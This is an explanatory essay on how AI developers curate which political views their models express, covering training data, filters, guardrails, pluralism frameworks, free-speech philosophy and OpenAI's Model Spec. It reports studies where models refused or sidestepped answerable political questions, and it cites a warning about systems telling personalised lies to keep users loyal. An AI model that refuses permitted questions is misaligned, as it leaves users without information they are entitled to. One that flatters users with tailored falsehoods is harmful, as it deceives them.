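# Should AI Systems Present One Official Set of Views or Many Perspectives?

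## How an AI system comes to have permitted and forbidden views

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which small piece is likely to come next. People use these assistants to write code and letters and to ask about elections, abortion, wars and vaccines. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, cite an estimate that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have used such assistants when deciding how to vote.

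AI companies decide, within any limits governments set, which answers from their models are acceptable. People disagree about how the companies should use that power. Some want a model to follow an official view, which is a position that a developer or government has decided the model should state or must not contradict. Others want a plural answer, which presents several reasonable positions without picking one. Many people want official views on some questions and plural answers on others.

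All of these policies require curation, which covers every choice that determines which views a model can express. Developers have to train a model to present several perspectives, just as they have to train it to present one set of views.

### From training text to finished answer

Curation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, most of it web pages. The model scores best when its predictions match the frequencies in the collection, so if writers answer some question with "yes" six times in ten, it should give "yes" a probability of about 0.6. In *Position*, a paper that supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) therefore expect a freshly pretrained model to roughly resemble the population that wrote its text.

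Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the published training data of three open models and used other language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. About 5% of documents in the pretraining collections had a political leaning, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The researchers then put 239 policy statements to the models and compared the models' positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions in the data. The average correlation was 0.88, and Ceron and colleagues claim only an association. The correlation is weaker evidence that a model's positions come from its own training data than it may seem, because the pretraining collections also correlate with one another at 0.96. A model would probably match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own.

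Before pretraining, developers remove text they consider harmful or low-quality. Some filters discard any text containing a word on a list, while others, called classifiers, score each text and discard it past a threshold. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a well-known list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate across the web, because the researchers chose many of the sentences for having divided the automated systems.

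Other work also suggests that a filter's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it removes. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that filters for "quality" leave most harmful sentences in place, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open pretraining collections often under-represent and misrepresent African American Language. Filtering seems to matter less for broad political direction. Ceron and colleagues studied collections that had been filtered to different degrees, and all of them lean the same way, though how strongly they lean varies on foreign and economic policy. The developer controls this stage, but a government can influence it by publishing state media that ends up in the collection.

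Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. Post-training strongly affects which absorbed positions the model will state and when it will refuse a request. It also tends to narrow the range of answers.

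Political material in post-training data can be scarce and lopsided. In the data for OLMo 3, one of the three open models, Ceron and colleagues found a political leaning in only about 2.5% of documents, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to one in the example conversations and 4.5 to one in the preference data. The model already leaned left before post-training began. Developers can also aim for balance during post-training. Anthropic, for example, has published character traits for its model Claude that include answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The developer sets the targets, but the people who write examples and rate answers also influence the model, less visibly. Sorensen and colleagues object that fitting a model to the average rating treats disagreement among raters as noise.

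Many of the targets come from a model specification, a company's published document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or outside developer can override, from defaults, which they can override. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. A specification has no effect until the company trains and tests models against it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the document. Askell and Carlsmith addressed Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, mainly to the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the constitution as the final authority, with which all other training and instructions should agree.

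A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's message. It can add a topic to avoid or a position to take without retraining, so it is the easiest way to change the model's behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and call for neutral terms. Businesses that build products on a model can usually write their own system prompts. OpenAI has promised never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT, but it lets outside developers set a point of view within safety limits. Askell and Carlsmith likewise want Claude to accept most changes that such businesses make to its default of political balance.

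Filters on the output come last. These are usually separate models, known as guardrails, that compare a prompt or an answer with a list of harm categories and block any match. They can only remove views. The categories depend on who wrote the list. Meta based the categories for its guardrail, Llama Guard, on its own usage policy. Stranisci and colleagues found that most of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts on text that had passed the pretraining filters concerned intellectual property and privacy. On the same text, 22.8% of the adverse verdicts from Qwen3Guard, the guardrail of the Chinese company Alibaba, fell under "Politically Sensitive". Agreement between the two guardrails was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so one product may block an answer that another delivers.

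Outsiders usually cannot tell which stage produced a given behaviour. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) asked several models 30 harmful political questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused all of them, Meta's Llama 3.3 answered 30%, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered 83%. Fisher and colleagues could only guess whether the gap came from extra filters around GPT-4o, which is a closed model, or from its training.

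### Five answers to one question

In autumn 2026 the UK Parliament was considering a bill to lower the voting age for parliamentary elections from 18 to 16. If a user asks whether the voting age should come down, a model could respond in at least five ways.

| Type of response | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with political questions." |
| Single verdict | "Yes. People who can work and pay tax at 16 should have a say in how the country spends the money." |
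| Plural answer | "Supporters argue that the law already trusts 16-year-olds with serious responsibilities. Opponents argue that most people of that age lack the experience to vote. Some would choose 17, or hold a referendum first." |
| Answer from a requested perspective | (The user has asked for an opponent's case.) "The age for voting should match the age for standing for Parliament, which is 18." |
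| Answers that vary across runs | "Yes" in about 51 runs out of 100, "No" in about 49. |

A refusal is easy to understand and takes no side within the answer. But it withholds information, and Fisher and colleagues warn that a model that refuses only one side's requests has a consistent slant towards one political side, even if each refusal looks neutral. A verdict such as "yes" counts as an official view only if a developer or government has set it. The same answer could also result from the balance of the training text, without anyone having chosen it.

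Sorensen and colleagues formally defined the other three responses. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its single output for a question $x$ includes every reasonable answer. These answers form the window $W(x)$, named after the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A developer could find the window by polling people, grouping their replies and dropping any group below some level of support.

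It is hard to decide where to set that level. Amendments to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) include proposals to keep the voting age at 18, to hold a referendum, and to set the age at 17, which its sponsors proposed to find out why the government had chosen 16. A low threshold would let 17 into the answer, and perhaps 14, while a high one would leave only 16 and 18. Sorensen and colleagues also see a risk of false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. They suggest stating how much support each position has, though the models of 2024 did this badly.

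Under steerable pluralism, a model answers faithfully from a particular perspective, such as a school of thought or a national culture, when the user asks for it. Someone must still decide which perspectives the model offers, and a broad label such as "conservative" or "Japanese" invites stereotypes. Steering also depends on the user knowing what to ask for, and someone who has never heard the argument about standing for Parliament will not request it.

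Under distributional pluralism a model gives different answers across repeated runs, in the proportions in which a population holds them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and the right side is the share of people in group $g$ who give it.

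The result then depends on the choice of $g$. The 51 and 49 in the table come from a poll of 500 people aged 16 and 17, which Bowles (2025) reported for ITV News. For Scottish respondents in 2016, the Scottish Election Study (2026) reports 45.3% in favour, 41.4% against and 13.3% neither, on a somewhat differently worded question. A model can also match the whole population while misrepresenting groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of a proposal and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) points out that copying a population also copies its exclusions, since existing inequalities shape the opinions that surveys record.

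The three kinds of pluralism can conflict. A model that matches the teenagers' proportions across repeated runs gives each person who asks once a flat "yes" or "no", which is the opposite of what Overton pluralism requires. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for work that models a population's views, such as testing a survey before real people answer it. They think it may not suit settings such as customer support, where a company needs tight control over what the model does.

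### Settled facts, disputed facts and disputed values

The question about the voting age contains several kinds of question, some of which have settled answers. For example, Austria, Brazil and Argentina let people vote at 16 in all elections, according to a briefing for the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust (2025), so presenting several perspectives on that point would be wrong.

Other parts are disputed facts, which have an answer that the evidence has not yet settled. Advocates of votes at 16 have argued that early voting builds a lasting habit. PoliticsHome (2025) described a study that seemed to show a substantial effect until a correction removed it, though other publications kept repeating the original result. The effect on election results is also uncertain. The House of Lords Library counted 120 constituencies in 2024 where 16- and 17-year-olds outnumbered the winning margin. How many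 of those seats would have had a different winner depends on how many 16- and 17-year-olds would have voted, and for whom.

Whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote is a disputed question of values that no study of turnout will settle. Few people want the same policy for settled facts, questions with weak evidence, and disputed values. A sensible reply to the user would state the law in Austria, report that the evidence on voting habits is weak, and lay out the competing views on who deserves a vote.

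The hard part is deciding which questions have one correct answer and which have several reasonable ones. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. Wide public support is enough to make a less certain answer reasonable. Read literally, this lets popular falsehoods into the Overton window, because a claim that a third of the country believes has "significant" support regardless of the evidence. Their framework allows restrictions from above, but someone has to impose them. Askell and Carlsmith draw the line elsewhere, asking Claude to represent multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. That leaves open whose consensus counts, and it implies that some moral questions are settled.

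Models and researchers sometimes disagree about which questions should get a direct answer. Fisher and colleagues asked models for opinions on statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and judged that a model should answer these directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented multiple views on 68.8% of them and avoided answering another 16.7%. Both models date from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the disagreement was about whether to treat a question as disputed or settled, and a better-informed model would not necessarily resolve it. Reclassifying a disputed question as settled is also the simplest way to turn a contested position into an official view.

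### Variety within an answer and variety across models

Fisher and colleagues also describe a form of neutrality that exists only across all the models in use, which they call the ecosystem level. They define it as variation, above some threshold, in the models' answers to the same question. As in a newspaper market, each model may have a slant, provided that the slants differ and users can choose among the models or compare them.

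AI systems can offer variety within each answer but none across models, or the reverse. Suppose ten companies all train their models to give the same careful summary of the case for and against votes at 16. Each answer covers both sides, but a position the summary omits, such as a voting age of 17, is missing from all ten models. If the models instead gave firm verdicts that differed, each answer would present only one view, but every position would be stated by some model. A law requiring balance in each answer would push companies towards the first arrangement, so it could reduce variety across models while increasing it within answers.

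Someone who uses only one assistant doesn't benefit from the differences between assistants. Fisher and colleagues add that users need to know each model's slant to choose sensibly, which developers rarely tell them. Users also had little variety to choose from when Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025, since most models leaned liberal. The training collections that Ceron and colleagues studied leaned in nearly the same political direction, which may be one reason. If competing developers start from much the same web text, their models will differ politically only as much as the developers make them differ through post-training, specifications, system prompts and filters.

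## Philosophical arguments for a single standard and for many views

Whether developers should make their models differ depends partly on what variety of opinion is good for. The best-known answer is in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill was arguing against governments that silence people for their opinions, whether or not the public supports it. An AI company that trains a model not to voice an opinion silences nobody, since anyone who holds the opinion can still publish it. But it does affect listeners, and most of Mill's argument is about them. He held that suppressing an opinion harms the people who reject it even more than the people who hold it.

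Mill's arguments apply to a model that leaves an opinion out, or that mentions it without explaining why anyone believes it. Nothing in Mill counts against a model that sets out each side's case on votes at 16 but gives no verdict of its own, because he wanted people to hear opinions and did not ask every institution to endorse one.

### Mill's arguments and a model that leaves a view out

Mill's first argument was that the silenced opinion may be true. People who suppress an opinion are sure that it is false, but people in every age have been sure of things that later ages found absurd. He considered the objection that governments also levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, and nobody thinks they should stop. Mill replied that people are entitled to act on an opinion only because others have been free to attack it and have failed, so suppression takes that entitlement away. In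 his example, people can trust Newton's physics because anyone may question it.

Mill's argument allows AI developers to train a model to say that vaccines do not cause autism, provided that critics, who have had every chance to refute the claim, keep that chance. The model makes refutation harder if it refuses to describe the critics' evidence or to help a researcher look for flaws in the consensus. As long as researchers can also use libraries, journals and rival models, one model's omission delays them by a few minutes. But if most researchers came to read the literature through a few assistants with the same omission, a mistake in the consensus could last much longer.

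A developer might justify omitting an opinion by saying that it is harmful, whether or not it is false. Mill also anticipated this argument. He wrote that the usefulness of an opinion is as open to dispute as its truth, and that judging an opinion harmful requires as much infallibility as judging it false. A company that uses a category such as "harmful misinformation" therefore still has to decide what is true.

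Mill thought it more common for two conflicting opinions each to contain part of the truth than for one to be true and the other false. In the eighteenth century, nearly all educated Europeans admired modern civilisation, and according to *On Liberty* they were closer to the truth than Rousseau, who attacked it. Rousseau was still worth hearing because he had noticed harms of civilised life that his opponents had missed. The UK amendment for a voting age of 17, meant to make the government explain its choice of 16, is a small example. The explanation would be useful even to people who choose 16 or 18. An AI answer that omits 17 probably also omits the question of why the government chose 16.

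On open political questions, Mill wanted people to encourage whichever opinion was in the minority, since it probably represented interests that the majority was neglecting. A model that gives each opinion space in proportion to its popularity does the opposite. This reasoning is much weaker for settled facts, because an opinion such as that the earth is flat contains no neglected part of the truth. Mill accepted that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, and he expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as knowledge improved.

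Even so, Mill saw a use for completely false opinions. Without opposition, he thought, people hold a true belief as a "dead dogma, not a living truth". They can repeat it but cannot defend it, and eventually they forget what it means. His main evidence was that Christians of his day professed that the poor are blessed but lived by the customs of their class, while the early Christians, who had enemies to answer, took their doctrines seriously. This evidence is about Victorian churchgoers, and experiments are needed to find out whether people who use AI understand a belief better after reading the opposing case.

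Mill also argued that people who hear objections only from their own teachers, with refutations attached, have not really heard them. They need to hear them from opponents who believe what they are saying. A plural answer does not meet this standard, because it summarises every position in the same even tone. Steerable pluralism comes closer. Where no real opponents exist, Mill wanted people to imagine them and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. He also regretted that modern education had nothing to replace the questioning of Socrates. A model that will play the opponent could be that replacement, but not if it presents only an official view or answers every request for one side's case with a summary of both.

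A critic might say that ordinary people don't need to hear objections as long as some expert can answer them. Mill replied that the experts must still hear the objections in their strongest form. He described how the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books and kept them from everyone else, but he thought this was impractical in his own time because books that scholars read would reach the public anyway. An AI company can check who is asking, so it could give approved researchers a model that discusses every objection and give the public one that does not. This largely removes the practical obstacle that reassured Mill.

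These arguments all rest on claims about what suppression does in practice. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* point out that suppressing a known falsehood may sometimes help the truth, and that other goods, such as national security, can outweigh the spread of true beliefs. Mill therefore gives a developer strong reasons to include opinions, but no absolute duty to include any particular one.

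### Markets, listeners and voters

In 1919 the US Supreme Court upheld twenty-year prison sentences for Russian immigrants who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, defending "free trade in ideas" and writing that the best test of truth is whether an idea can win acceptance in competition with others (excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States*). People now call this the marketplace of ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* reports that few scholars still believe the truth will win this competition, given the evidence on the limits of human reasoning. It attributes to Mill the more modest claim that open discussion finds the truth more reliably than an arbiter who announces it and suppresses everything else.

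Even the hopeful version of the marketplace argument fits the market for AI models poorly. Ideas compete in that market only if different models state them, and most models start from similar web text. Customers also choose models for reasons other than truth. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) adds that customers cannot pay to avoid falsehoods they cannot detect, and that many of the benefits of a truthful model go to people who did not buy it. It compares the problem to corruption, which persists in many countries although customers would rather deal with honest firms. Competition limits any one developer's power, but it gives little reason to expect the best-supported answer to become the most popular.

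The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon based his 1972 theory on the autonomy of listeners. His central rule, the Millian Principle, lists two harms that a government may never use to justify restricting speech:

- the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs
- the harm they go on to do because speech convinced them that it was worth doing.

Scanlon argued that autonomous people must see themselves as the final judges of what to believe, and so could not accept the authority of a state that kept the grounds for judgement from them.

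This principle rules out a law that makes models omit an argument because voters might find it persuasive. It doesn't directly bind a private company, which claims no authority over its users. Scanlon also distinguished giving people reasons to do harm from giving them the means, and he allowed governments to restrict speech that provides the means, such as instructions for making nerve gas. By the same reasoning, a model could refuse to explain how to make a weapon and still set out the arguments for a policy most people find repugnant. The line between reasons and means is not always clear. In an example from the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, telling a bank robber about one bank's lax security could count as supplying either.

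In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, Scanlon later called the theory mistaken in important respects, though he still preferred theories based on autonomy to their main rivals, which are based on democracy. Godfrey-Smith (2026) still draws on the 1972 paper but notes that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on Scanlon's theory, concerns listeners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz: people who had to choose would rather hear everyone else's views on a question than voice their own. The argument suits AI well because the case for having a model present many opinions is mainly that its users gain from reading them.

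Alexander Meiklejohn, another American philosopher, based free speech on the needs of voters. Meiklejohn's *Free Speech* (1948) takes the town meeting as its example. Citizens meet as equals to decide about roads and schools, but the meeting cannot start until a moderator calls for silence and enforces rules about who speaks when. Meiklejohn thought such limits were compatible with free speech if voters still heard the arguments they needed. He wanted "everything worth saying" to be said, a phrase that Today in Civil Liberties History's *Meiklejohn* dates to July 1948. Meeting that standard requires covering the arguments, but not giving every speaker a turn. An AI model that gave each serious argument about the voting age once would come closer to it than a thousand people repeating two slogans.

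Someone still has to judge what is worth saying, and users cannot overrule an AI company the way a town meeting can overrule its moderator. Meiklejohn's theory also offers little guidance for a model that people ask about religion, art or how to live, because it focuses on politics. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, critics object that it undervalues nonpolitical expression.

### Which role an AI system plays

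People expect a newspaper columnist, a librarian and a tax official to handle the same question differently. Some of the disagreement about AI probably arises because people compare it to different roles.

If a model is a speaker, or a company speaks through it, then its main duty is honesty. Speakers may defend their opinions or keep them private. On this view, a company may build an openly conservative or socialist model. Fisher and colleagues count companies' free-speech rights among the considerations against political neutrality. But people who open an assistant to fix a spreadsheet may also ask it about an election, and they didn't choose it for its opinions the way readers choose a columnist.

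An editor selects other people's opinions and takes responsibility for the selection. Readers tolerate a newspaper's slant partly because they know what it is and can buy a rival paper. Curating training data is a lot like editing, but an editor can name the article she rejected and say why, whereas a developer that changes the data mixture often cannot tell which opinions it has made less likely.

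A library should give its readers access to books, including those the librarian thinks are wrong. This is close to steerable pluralism. The comparison fails because a model writes new sentences, whereas a library keeps each author's words in a separate volume under the author's name. The model therefore has to choose an order, a length and an emphasis even when it is only reporting what others think.

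Teachers have authority over what their pupils believe, and the pupils can't easily leave. People usually expect teachers to present settled facts as settled and to help pupils reason about disputed values without recruiting them to a side. The sensible reply about the voting age did both. However, teachers also leave things out because a class is not ready for them, and an adult who asks an AI a question has not agreed to that.

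Civil servants serve governments of any party and keep their own politics out of their work. This duty suits a model that a government deploys to explain how to register to vote, but it would be poorly suited to a novelist's writing assistant. Civil servants also explain and carry out government policy, so a model in this role would state official views by design, and citizens would need to find criticism of them elsewhere.

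One model can do all of these jobs, so its duty has to depend on how it is used. What seems to matter most is how easily the user could have gone elsewhere and whether they know whose view the answer expresses. Many people rely on only one general-purpose assistant, and developers rarely disclose its slant. That favours a default close to the teacher's duty, with users free to ask for the columnist's approach instead.

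### The case for one standard

People who want a common standard worry that a listener who hears everything cannot tell which parts are true, a different concern from the censorship that worried Mill, Holmes and Meiklejohn.

Someone deciding whether to vaccinate a child can't rerun the clinical trials. If an AI presents several views, that person has to weigh them, which is the hardest step and one they are poorly equipped to take. Specialists who have already weighed the evidence can give the result in a sentence. Mill himself thought that, on any matter that is not self-evident, only one person in a hundred is capable of judging.

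Alvin Goldman's *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991) defends the practice of controlling what information people receive, without leaving the choice to them, in order to make their beliefs more accurate. His main example was the courtroom, where judges keep some evidence from juries, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight and reach more wrong verdicts. Schools do something similar when they leave creationism out of biology lessons. Most people accept at least some of these practices, so it can't be wrong in every case to withhold information for the audience's own good. Goldman thought the merits depend on factors such as how well the gatekeeper and the audience each judge information, and whether the audience can get the omitted information elsewhere.

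A model that declines to make the case against vaccines is withholding information, as the judge does when excluding evidence. But the judge withholds it from twelve people for one trial, after hearing lawyers for both sides, and an appeal court can reverse the ruling. A developer can withhold an argument from millions of people indefinitely, and nobody in the process has the job of defending that argument. Goldman's conditions would justify some omissions by developers, mainly where the evidence is very strong and users can easily find the omitted material elsewhere.

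A common standard also makes it easier to hold somebody responsible. Laws against lying often require an intention to deceive, people who lie risk their reputations, and anyone who organises a large deception needs accomplices who might talk. Evans and colleagues argue that these restraints work poorly on AI systems, which may have no clear intentions or concern for reputation and can spread falsehoods without human accomplices. They therefore propose higher standards of truthfulness for AI than for people. There would also be fewer objections to enforcing high standards on AI, since monitoring a model's statements is more acceptable than monitoring everything a person says, and a person's freedom to lie probably deserves more protection than a machine's. Outsiders can test a model's answers against a published standard, but the test is of little use if the standard permits such a wide range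 of answers that hardly any single one could break it.

Then there is equal treatment. A pensioner and a student who ask whether a medicine is safe should get the same facts. Fisher and colleagues call this uniform neutrality and write it as

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L),$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ is the question, and $K$ and $L$ are two different sets of accompanying information. A model that breaks this condition could tell each user whatever keeps that user loyal, and Evans and colleagues warn of systems that tell personalised lies to millions. The condition is not enough to make a model fair, because a model that urged everyone to vote for the same party would satisfy it.

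Protection from harm is the least controversial argument for a single standard, and even defenders of free speech accept a version of it. Mill would have allowed a newspaper to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but he would have let the state punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Holmes accepted limits on speech that threatens immediate danger. In these cases there is no time for discussion to correct a mistake. Likewise, a user who has just swallowed poison could die if an AI system offers a range of perspectives instead of one correct instruction.

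Most of these arguments work only if the standard is more reliable than the users' own judgement. That assumption is reasonable for vaccine safety but much less so for whether 16-year-olds deserve the vote. Experts can measure turnout in Austria, where 16-year-olds can vote, but they have no comparable way to measure who deserves a say.

### Who decides what is true

Whoever sets a common standard may be wrong or dishonest. Evans and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which certifiers would test AI systems before release and adjudicators would examine challenged statements afterwards. Both would look for "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They would give a system no credit for sincerity, because doing so could reward systems that come to believe convenient falsehoods.

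The proposal controls how confidently a model answers questions that adjudicators cannot settle. They could penalise a flat assertion that high minimum wages don't reduce employment, but accept an answer that reports the evidence for that conclusion and adds that many people disagree. Even a statement that the earth seems flat could pass if the model added that almost every scientist rejects it. This is far weaker than requiring an official view, since the model may contradict the adjudicators as long as it says so. Users would still hear the kind of dissent Mill defended, and those who cannot judge the evidence would get a warning.

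Evans and colleagues think users might ignore caveats, as most people ignore terms of service, and that a skilled deceiver could mislead people by stating a falsehood with enough hesitation. They suggest requiring a model to explain the consensus whenever it disagrees with the consensus. They also admit that a truthful system could still cherry-pick its evidence, and they suggest that users ask follow-up questions, but this won't help someone who has no idea what is missing.

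Capture is a more serious danger. A government could appoint sympathetic adjudicators, whose rulings would become precedents. Later adjudicators might use AI systems that the body had already approved, so the original error could last for years. Evans and colleagues therefore want adjudicators to rely on evidence instead of precedent and to reopen their rulings. They treat any ban on an opinion, whatever caveats accompany it, as a warning sign. They tentatively prefer several bodies to one, although having more bodies gives groups more chances to capture at least one. Decentralised systems such as Wikipedia and prediction markets might be harder to capture. Evans and colleagues recommend experiments and leave the design open.

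Their scheme also needs evaluators who understand a subject at least as well as the models do. When they wrote in 2021, a panel of experts could outperform AI on almost every question. That is no longer true in every field, so evaluators will increasingly depend on other AI systems, which somebody also has to curate.

The present arrangement isn't safe either. Developers already decide what their models treat as true, and users who think a developer has made a mistake usually have nowhere to appeal. The risk of a Ministry of Truth is a good reason to protect caveated dissent and to require public reasons for rulings, but not to prefer the judgements that companies now make in private.

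### Public reason as a middle position

The American philosopher John Rawls wanted people to share political standards without first agreeing on a religion or a philosophy of life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that free people will always disagree, often reasonably, about such comprehensive doctrines, his term for overall views of what is right and good. He thought citizens deciding fundamental political questions should give one another reasons that people with different comprehensive doctrines could accept, which he called public reason. "Scripture forbids it" is not such a reason, but "It would deny some citizens the equal protection of the law" is, even among people who dispute whether it is true.

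A model that followed public reason would discuss the voting age by considering whether 16-year-olds can make political judgements and whether excluding them is fair to them. It would not argue that God gave authority to the old. It would take a position on the equality of citizens and the value of evidence, but not on religion.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied this approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to discover the true morality and build it into their systems. Gabriel discussed three ways to find such principles. Developers could look for values on which different doctrines already agree, with human rights as the leading candidate. They could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's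 "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Or they could combine people's actual views through voting or a similar procedure.

These methods can give different results, and each depends on decisions about whom to include. Rawls's theory depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which Fisher and colleagues say he left vague on purpose. Somebody must therefore decide which views a model may treat as unreasonable, which is a milder form of the problem of the judge. Even human rights are less settled in practice than Gabriel's proposal requires, since the models Fisher and colleagues tested differed in whether they treated them as an open question.

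Rawls also limited public reason mainly to judges, officials, candidates and voters dealing with fundamental political questions. He did not expect churches or universities to follow it. A user who wants to understand Catholic teaching on abortion needs the Catholic reasons, and a model that removed them would be useless to that user. Public reason therefore works better as a test of the rules behind a model's answers than as a filter on the answers themselves. A company can ask whether users of different faiths and parties could all accept its policy on when the model gives a verdict, and still let the model explain any doctrine in full.

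### Whether neutrality is impossible

Developers often present balanced answers as neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, is impossible for people and AI systems alike. They give several reasons:

- Neutrality is itself based on values such as tolerance and civility.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, since a moderate position is also a position.
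- Doing nothing helps whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

They add that training data and human raters have biases, and that a model whose answers vary from run to run may be neutral on average but biased in any one answer.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the impossibility of neutrality as established and recommends Overton pluralism as an alternative. But the argument doesn't fully establish that impossibility. A referee can value fair play without supporting either team. Similarly, a model that values tolerance can't be neutral between tolerance and persecution, but it can be neutral between supporters and opponents of voting at 16. The point about moderates counts against a model that recommends a compromise, but not against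 one that reports both positions and recommends nothing.

The claim about inaction is correct if neutrality means having equal effects on both sides. But equal effects are a poor goal, because a fair answer should help the side with better evidence. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) considers a model trained to leave voting intentions unchanged. Such a model would have to withhold good arguments, or even make false statements, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

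Something can be hard to verify and still be possible, and verification is hard mainly for intentions and distant consequences. Stray suggests asking people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view, which tests the answer itself. Because of biased data and random variation, current models will sometimes fail to be neutral, but engineers may be able to make those failures rarer and smaller.

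Fisher and colleagues recommend approximating neutrality, so they also need it to be a coherent idea. If no neutral position existed even in principle, there would be nothing to approximate. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Their recommendation makes more sense if there are several kinds of neutrality, such as equal effects, equal treatment and equal coverage, and no model can achieve all of them at once.

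Fisher and colleagues' eight techniques for approximating neutrality fit that reading. They include refusal, presenting all reasonable views, openly labelling a bias, and relying on differences between models. Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Refusal is safe and clear but not useful. Presenting all reasonable views is fair and useful, but it can give the reader too much text. Overton pluralism is closely related to this technique, so it is better understood as a way to approximate neutrality than as an alternative to it.

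The impossibility argument therefore works against a company that calls its model neutral without saying between whom or in what respect. A company can avoid this objection by making a more specific claim that people on both sides can check, for instance that its model states the case equally well for and against letting 16-year-olds vote.

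## The rules AI companies write for their own models

People can check a company's claims about balance only if it publishes the rules behind them, and most large developers now publish at least something. OpenAI's Model Spec sorts questions by type and gives sample answers. Anthropic's constitution leaves more to the model's judgement. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes system prompts for its model Grok, while Meta and Google have mostly made short announcements.

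### How OpenAI sorts questions

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to answer factual questions with the position that has the strongest scientific support. On moral questions the model should describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. The exception is a fundamental violation of human rights, which it should clearly call wrong. If there is no valid opposing view, OpenAI wants a straight answer. Its examples include these:

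| Request | Answer OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | One answer, based on the evidence |
| Should slavery be legal? | One answer: slavery is wrong |
| Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | "Yes" |
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Laws, norms and cultural views, with no stance |
| Should taxes be increased on the wealthy? | Arguments for and against |
| Write an argument that Stalin was a good leader | The argument, with a reminder that his regime killed millions |
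| What's the story of Tiananmen Square? | An account of the 1989 protests and massacre, and of China's censorship of the subject |
| Help me make a bomb | Refusal |

OpenAI's rules allow its models to refuse only prohibited content. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a way of pushing an agenda because, in its view, staying silent endorses the status quo. Its rules also forbid a reply about Tiananmen Square that covers only the monuments and parades.

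The Spec contains no test for whether an opposing view is valid, so its sample answers largely determine which views count as valid. Some of them present only one side of questions that people dispute. For example, if a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the model should say "Absolutely!", and OpenAI marks as a violation a reply that turns to the country's unfinished work for marginalised groups. The simple yes is probably right for a user who wants reassurance. But some Americans object to the holiday, and OpenAI has decided that the answer should leave out their objection unless the user asks for it.

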